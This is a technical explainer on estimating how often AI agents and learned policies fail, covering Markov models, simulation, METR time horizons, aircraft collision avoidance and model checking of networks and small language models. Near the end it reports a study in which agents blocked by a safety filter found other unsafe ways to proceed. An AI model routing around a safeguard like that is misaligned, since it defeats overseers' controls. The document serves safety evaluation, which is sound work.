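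*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses another test, which checks whether applying the one-step probabilities twice gives the observed two-step probabilities. In the example, the fitted chain predicts that 12.0% of running systems fail within two steps, and the true figure is 11.7%. Detecting such a small difference would probably take thousands of runs, although the same chain is wrong by 46 percentage points at step 50. A better check is to fit the chain to the early steps of some long runs and compare its predictions with what happened later.

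Rare accidents are also easy to miss. If only one run in 1,000 ends in an accident, a chain can predict success times very well and still be completely wrong about which situations are dangerous. Accepting a first-order chain is even less informative when the data set is small, because a second-order chain has to overcome the penalty for its extra parameters.

Repeated attempts at the same task can reveal differences between tasks that single attempts cannot. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, and every run ends with probability 0.2 at each step. A chain with one active state, which moves to success and to failure with probability 0.1 each per step, is correct for single runs at every horizon. But it predicts that two attempts at a randomly chosen task will both succeed 25% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*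 recommends looking for this kind of gap. The gap appears only if the hidden difference is between tasks. If each run's outcome is instead drawn at random regardless of the task, the two attempts are independent and there is no gap.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The same difficulty arises in a debate about how AI agents fail on long tasks. The research organisation METR measures how long people take on each of a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success against human time. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its curve reaches 50%.

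Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves, which is that an agent has a constant probability of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This model is a Markov chain with one active state, and the time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

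The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He judged the overall fit about as good as that of METR's curve, which has two parameters instead of one, but he had not compared the two formally.

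In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves, which have an additional shape parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and a shape below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimated shape was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

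The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon. These are the predictions of three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The log-logistic curve is the kind that METR uses, with its slope set to match an 80% horizon of 15 minutes:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 51 seconds | 6% |
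| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

Ord notes that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, which leaves the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

A falling curve of this kind does not show that the hazard falls during any one task. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that tasks with different constant hazards would produce the same pattern, as the safe and fragile runs do. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the argument exact. Every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is an average of constant-hazard curves. For a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of h minutes, the tasks' hazards λ must follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging over them gives

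∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

which is the log-logistic curve. More data on single attempts would not help, because the two explanations predict identical results.

Other evidence suggests that differences between tasks can mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 software-agent runs in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

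Zhao solves this with repeated attempts. If a task has a constant hazard λ, two independent attempts at length t both succeed with probability (e^(−λt))² = e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one attempt succeeds at length 2t. Averaged over tasks, the rate at which two one-hour attempts both succeed should therefore match the success rate of one two-hour attempt. The matching length is less than two hours if the hazard rises during a task, and more if it falls.

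Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. Zhao also compared attempts only across batches, so that technical problems shared within a batch would not count as agreement between attempts. In that comparison, the intervals indicated a hazard that rises at least some of the time for all five of the strongest models in the older data set and for three of five in the newer one. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals indicated this for none of ten models.

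The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same distribution of difficulty, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder per minute, the hazard would appear to rise during each task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also argues against a constant hazard, using 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones. The paper concludes that success declines faster than a constant failure rate predicts, because one error tends to lead to others. The drop from short to medium tasks may support this conclusion, but the lack of further decline on the longest tasks does not. Clustered errors are also a doubtful explanation, because for a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs without any error and should make success decline more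 slowly.

Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping after the first part, the first two parts and so on. This would show how the risk changes during a task without assuming that different tasks are comparable.

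## What safety evaluations have shown

Engineers have applied both methods to aircraft, to neural networks that play small games and, more recently, to language models. In several of these evaluations, the method not used would have given a different result, or the same result with much less computation. For the most capable AI models, evaluators can so far only count the outcomes of a few runs.

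### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration has led the development of its successor, ACAS X. The designers of ACAS X model an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP, calculate the best advisory for every state in advance and store the results in a table. The basic model has five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they meet horizontally, and the last advisory. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

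An engineer who has a table of advisories and a Markov model of flight can analyze a collision avoidance system exactly. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied whether formal verification was practical for ACAS X. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) describes how to compute the probability of events such as a near mid-air collision from every state of the chain, along with the most likely sequence of states leading to each event. This analysis covers encounters that a simulation might never produce, and designers can use the most likely sequences to find where the advisories go wrong.

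The results hold only for the model, which has to stay small. With 40 values for each variable, five variables give about 100 million states, and a sixth would raise this to 4 billion. The model therefore simplifies pilots, sensors and manoeuvres. If the designers check the advisories with the same model they used to choose them, an error in the model affects both steps, and the check cannot reveal it.

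*Policy Validation* uses a simplified aircraft problem to show that a policy can perform differently when the real aircraft differs from the model used to choose it. The policy is optimal for an aircraft that can change its vertical speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. If the real limit is 0.25, the aircraft takes 20 seconds instead of 5 to reach a climb rate of 5 metres per second, and the policy performs poorly from some starting states. If the limit is 1.25, the policy is slightly safer than expected. The chapter recommends choosing the policy with a simple model and evaluating it with the most detailed model that can be justified.

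Simulation can use a more detailed model than exact analysis can. Large simulations of ACAS X draw encounters at random and can include sensor errors and pilots who react late or not at all. In such simulations, the pilot's performance affected safety much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X did, and the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was often higher than in conventional estimates. The simpler models had therefore left out something important, and solving them more precisely would not have revealed it.

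Simulation estimates the collision probability imprecisely because collisions are rare. With three collisions in the textbook's 10,000 encounters, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.00004 to 0.00064, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.00006 to 0.00088, so its upper end is 14 times its lower end. Unlike exact analysis, neither interval shows which starting states are dangerous.

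### Neural networks, one state at a time

A neural network does not store its advisories in a readable table, but an engineer can build one by running the network in each state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a program that does this for every state the policy can reach, after which the model checker Storm solves the resulting Markov chain.

One of their tests was Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a 4×4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. Only a third of the moves go in the intended direction, and the others go sideways. The trained network's chain had 14 states, and the player's probability of falling was 0.18. Solving the equations for this grid shows that no policy can reach the frisbee with probability above 14/17, or about 0.82, so the network had learned an optimal policy. Under that policy, the player could fall only from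 one square, which lies between two holes.

Frozen Lake is small enough for either method. A game in which a player has to avoid two moving obstacles is much harder for exact analysis:

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Building | Solving | Mean steps to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 1 million | 29 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes | 471 |
| 11×11 | 1.8 million | 52 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes | 546 |
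| 12×12 | 3.0 million | 89 million | 110 minutes | failed | unknown |

The number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, because the player and the two obstacles each have two coordinates. Fixing the policy hardly reduces the number of states, but it removes about three quarters of the transitions. With fewer transitions, the 10×10 game could be solved on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Storm ran out of memory on the same laptop when given the full MDP.

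Simulation would have been a reasonable alternative here. If the risk of a collision is roughly constant, the standard deviation of the number of steps is about as large as its mean, and 384 games are enough to estimate the mean to within 10%. On the 10×10 grid, those games would take about 181,000 steps, compared with a million network queries to build the chain. Estimating the mean to within 1% would take 18 million steps. Because simulation needs little memory, it would also have given an answer for the 12×12 grid.

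### Networks that choose at random

The 2022 program treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker later included every action with a positive probability, which changed the collision probability in their wall-climbing game from 0 to 1. The correction takes much more computation, and for that game it increased the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from about two and a half minutes to 22 minutes.

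In the game with two obstacles, the probability of a collision in fewer than 100 steps was 0.84 with or without the same correction, although the correction raised the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the analysis time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. An engineer cannot know in advance whether the correction will matter. A hundred simulated games with the real random policy would have estimated the collision probability to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to show whether the shortcut is badly wrong.

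An engineer cannot query a network with continuous inputs at every point, but can divide the state space into cells and use a verification tool to find all the actions the network might output in each cell. Using the worst of these actions in the calculation gives an upper bound on the accident probability. Smaller cells make the bound tighter but increase the number of states. This approach has produced useful bounds for collision avoidance networks loosely based on ACAS X.

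### Simulating the network instead

Deep statistical model checking uses the network in the same way but simulates runs instead of building the chain. At each step of a run, the network chooses the action, and the next state is drawn at random from the MDP's transition probabilities. In an experiment described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a game in which a car has to reach a goal in few steps without hitting a wall.

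This removes the memory limit, but the program still requires a formal model of the environment that a computer can run. The statistical calculation needs no formal model and would work equally well with an ordinary driving simulator.

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives a reason to evaluate whole runs rather than individual decisions. A network can copy an expert's action in every state of Frozen Lake except one and still fall into a hole because of that one mistake. Its accuracy would be almost perfect, but it would perform badly. The paper recommends simulating both the network and the expert and comparing their average rewards. Its experiment on Frozen Lake used between 1 and 100 runs. If each run either succeeds or fails, a success rate estimated from 100 runs has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Solving a grid with 1,000 squares exactly would take about a second.

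Exact analysis is useful when an engineer wants to compare many versions of a policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) analyses a sepsis treatment policy on a model with hundreds of states, removing one input of the policy at a time and recomputing the probability that the patient survives. The input whose removal lowered this probability most also ranked as the most important on a separate measure in 93.4% of states. With survival probabilities of around 80%, measuring the difference between two versions to within one percentage point by simulation would take about 12,000 independent simulated patients for each version. The differences from exact analysis are exact only for the model, which researchers built from hospital records, so its transition probabilities have sampling errors.

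### Language models on small games

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (October 2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb applied the method to five small language models. At each step, their program gives the model a prompt containing only the rules and the current state, asks for the next action and converts the answer into a move. The model has no memory of earlier moves, so the process is Markov by design.

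The results for Frozen Lake were:

| Policy | Probability of falling | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

Four of the five models did hardly better than a random player, who falls on this grid with a probability of about 0.986.

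Mistral's probability of falling is 0, but its chain has only four states and ten transitions. The only behaviour on this grid that fits those numbers is to answer "up" in every square of the top row, so the player slides left and right along the edge without ever falling or reaching the frisbee. The probability of falling is therefore misleading without the probability of reaching the goal. Simulation would also have given 0, and the engineer would have noticed the problem only by watching the runs or seeing that they never ended.

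In a second game, a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel. The chains of four models each had 11 states and 11 transitions, so each state led to exactly one other state or back to itself. Because nothing in these chains is random, a single simulated run would have given the same answer as the exact analysis. DeepSeek-R1 gave invalid answers in two of its six states. The program uses a default action in such cases, so the result of 0 reflects both the model and this default.

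The third game was a simple stock market. Llama 3.2 had a 0.15 probability of going bankrupt, and three other models had a probability of 0. Llama 3.2's chain, the largest in the study, had 691 states. The program stopped DeepSeek-R1 after five hours without a result. The model had needed an average of about 15 minutes for each state of Frozen Lake, presumably because it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

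These models are small by current standards, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find the best prompts, so the study is better evidence about the method than about what language models can do.

### What a fixed seed checks

A language model normally chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. This makes the model a deterministic policy, which the program can check exactly. But another seed can give a different policy, so the accident probability for one seed may differ from the model's in normal use.

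For example, suppose a language model controls the four-state machine. In "degraded", it repairs the fault 90% of the time and carries on the other 10%. Carrying on leads to an accident at that step with probability 0.10, and repairing never does. On average, the step from "degraded" to an accident therefore has probability 0.01, as before, so the probability of an accident per run is still 1 in 911.

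With a fixed seed, the model makes the same decision every time the machine is in "degraded". For nine seeds out of ten, it always repairs the fault, and the calculated accident probability is 0. For the rest, it always carries on, and the probability is 1 in 92. These calculations are exact, but no seed gives the correct accident probability.

Averaging the results over many seeds gives 1 in 920, which is very close to 1 in 911 because the machine rarely makes this decision twice in a run. The average can be much further off when a run returns to the same state many times. With a fixed seed, the model either chooses the dangerous action on the first visit or never does, whereas in normal use it may choose it on any visit.

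The proper solution is to include the probability of every action, as Gross and Spieker did for neural networks. This requires the model's probabilities, which the software that ran these language models didn't provide. If a model answers with a single word, its probabilities for the possible words are enough. If it reasons first, the probability of an action is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can calculate exactly. The evaluator would have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times in each state, and the result would have the same kinds of error as a learned chain.

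### Storing the answers

Nearly all the time in the language-model study went into running the models. Exact analysis may need fewer queries than simulation, because it needs only one answer per state, while a simulation visits the same states repeatedly. Llama's 691 states took 678 seconds, about one second each. Estimating its bankruptcy probability by simulation to within one percentage point takes about 4,900 runs. If each run had 20 steps and every step needed a new query, this would take about 27 hours.

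The difference disappears if the simulator stores each answer and reuses it when the same state recurs. With a fixed seed, this doesn't affect the results, because the model would give the same answer anyway. The simulation then needs at most 691 queries, and fewer if the runs never reach some of the states. Without a fixed seed, reusing one random answer for a state would have the same effect as fixing the seed, so the simulator would need to store the action probabilities instead, if it has access to them.

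Once the answers are in memory, both methods take less than a second for a chain of this size, but exact analysis has no sampling error. It also queries the states that simulated runs rarely reach, where an accident may begin. Simulation can skip those states, which saves queries if the chain is large and the event of interest is common.

Simulation can also give a rough result before it is complete. After 100 runs, an evaluator has an estimate and an interval. The program that stopped DeepSeek-R1 after five hours gave no result, although it could have used the unfinished chain to bound the bankruptcy probability. Counting every state without an answer as safe would give a lower bound, and counting them all as bankrupt would give an upper bound.

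### Counting successes of frontier models

Evaluations of the most capable models use much longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has models attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its results from 2026 include 3 successes in 10 attempts and 6 successes in 10 attempts. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are very wide:

| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval |
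|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap for most of their length. If both results came from the same success probability of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. But 3 successes in 10 show that the attack is possible, which may be what a safety team most needs to know. No successes in 10 would be weak evidence that it is impossible, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails all ten attempts in 60% of tests.

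Exact analysis cannot narrow these intervals because nobody has a transition model of the test. The agent's next action depends on everything it has read and written so far, and the network's response depends on the files, passwords and running programs on many computers. The test software can run commands, but it contains no list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

Learning the chain from the ten attempts wouldn't help either. The attempts are complete runs from one starting state, so the learned chain would give 3/10 again. This would be true even if the evaluator merged similar states, as ProbGuard and TraceToChain do for simpler tasks.

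If an attack has three equally difficult stages and a success rate of 30%, starting some attempts at a later stage, as in multilevel splitting, would reduce the number of stage trials by only about 10%. This method would be more useful for a task that an agent never completes, because the evaluator could find out which stage the agent fails at. The evaluator would have to restore the agent's transcript as well as the state of the computers, since an agent that had not carried out the earlier stages itself might behave differently.

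*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language model agents, and found no system that formally guarantees safety for an agent's whole task. One obstacle is that someone must first write the task and its safety rules in a formal language. An exact probability would be useless if the rule had been translated wrongly, and on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary text into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

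The review also describes a study in which a filter blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Counting only blocked actions would make this filter look very effective, so evaluators should count the outcomes of whole runs. Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding comes from a single study, and they give seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

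Larger benchmarks reduce sampling error, but usually by adding tasks. The review cites a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%. If the cases are independent, the margin of error for a score of 60% is only about 2 percentage points. However, the score is an average over many different tasks, so it may be a poor guide to the probability of failure on the most dangerous one.

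### Solving a model and testing the policy

The two methods can also be combined. In the aircraft problem, exact analysis of a coarse model showed which starting positions were dangerous, and importance sampling then simulated those positions more often. Designers can replay the most likely routes to a collision in a detailed simulator to check whether they are real or artifacts of the simplified model.

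*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses exact analysis to choose the states in which to query a policy. The method starts from an MDP of the environment and assumes nothing about the policy. For each state, it calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve. It then ranks states by the difference in safety between their best and worst actions, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It queries the policy in the states where this difference is largest, removes the actions the policy did not choose, and repeats the calculation.

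For example, suppose that a deterministic policy for the four-state machine chooses in "degraded" whether to repair the fault or carry on, with the same risks as before. Before querying the policy, the engineer knows that the accident probability is either 0 or 1 in 92. There is no decision to make in "working", so a single query in "degraded" shows which it is.

In a larger test, a robot had to avoid lava on a slippery grid with 196 states. After 33 queries, the method had shown that the policy was safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. When it chose states at random, it had to query nearly all of them. These results are proofs if the MDP is correct and the policy is deterministic. For most states, even the worst choices in the states that were not queried could not have changed the result.

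The second test covered control policies for a drone that had to reach a goal with at least a 95% probability of avoiding buildings and staying within bounds. The model had 25,517 states, with one policy for each of five wind levels. The original designers had intended all five policies to be safe, but at the two highest wind levels the method found 15 and 775 states, respectively, from which the policy was unsafe and another policy could have been safe.

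For comparison, Pranger and colleagues also ran ordinary random tests with a budget of 50,000 queries. These produced 613 and 1,120 failures at the same two wind levels, but the numbers do not measure the same thing, because a single crash doesn't show that the probability of staying safe is below 95%. The crash may also have been unavoidable under any policy from the state where the test started. To tell these cases apart by simulation alone, an engineer would have to repeat the test many times from each state.

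One evaluation of a skiing game with about 2.2 million states grouped similar states and tested only a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the total time from 127 minutes to 86. However, the evaluation could no longer guarantee safety, because the policy might be unsafe in an untested state.

Making fewer queries saves little time when the policy is a small neural network. In the lava test, queries took only 0.11 of the 12.3 seconds. The savings would be much larger for a slow language model with a fixed seed. At 15 minutes per state, as with DeepSeek-R1 on Frozen Lake, querying all 196 states would take 49 hours, while 33 queries would take a little over eight.
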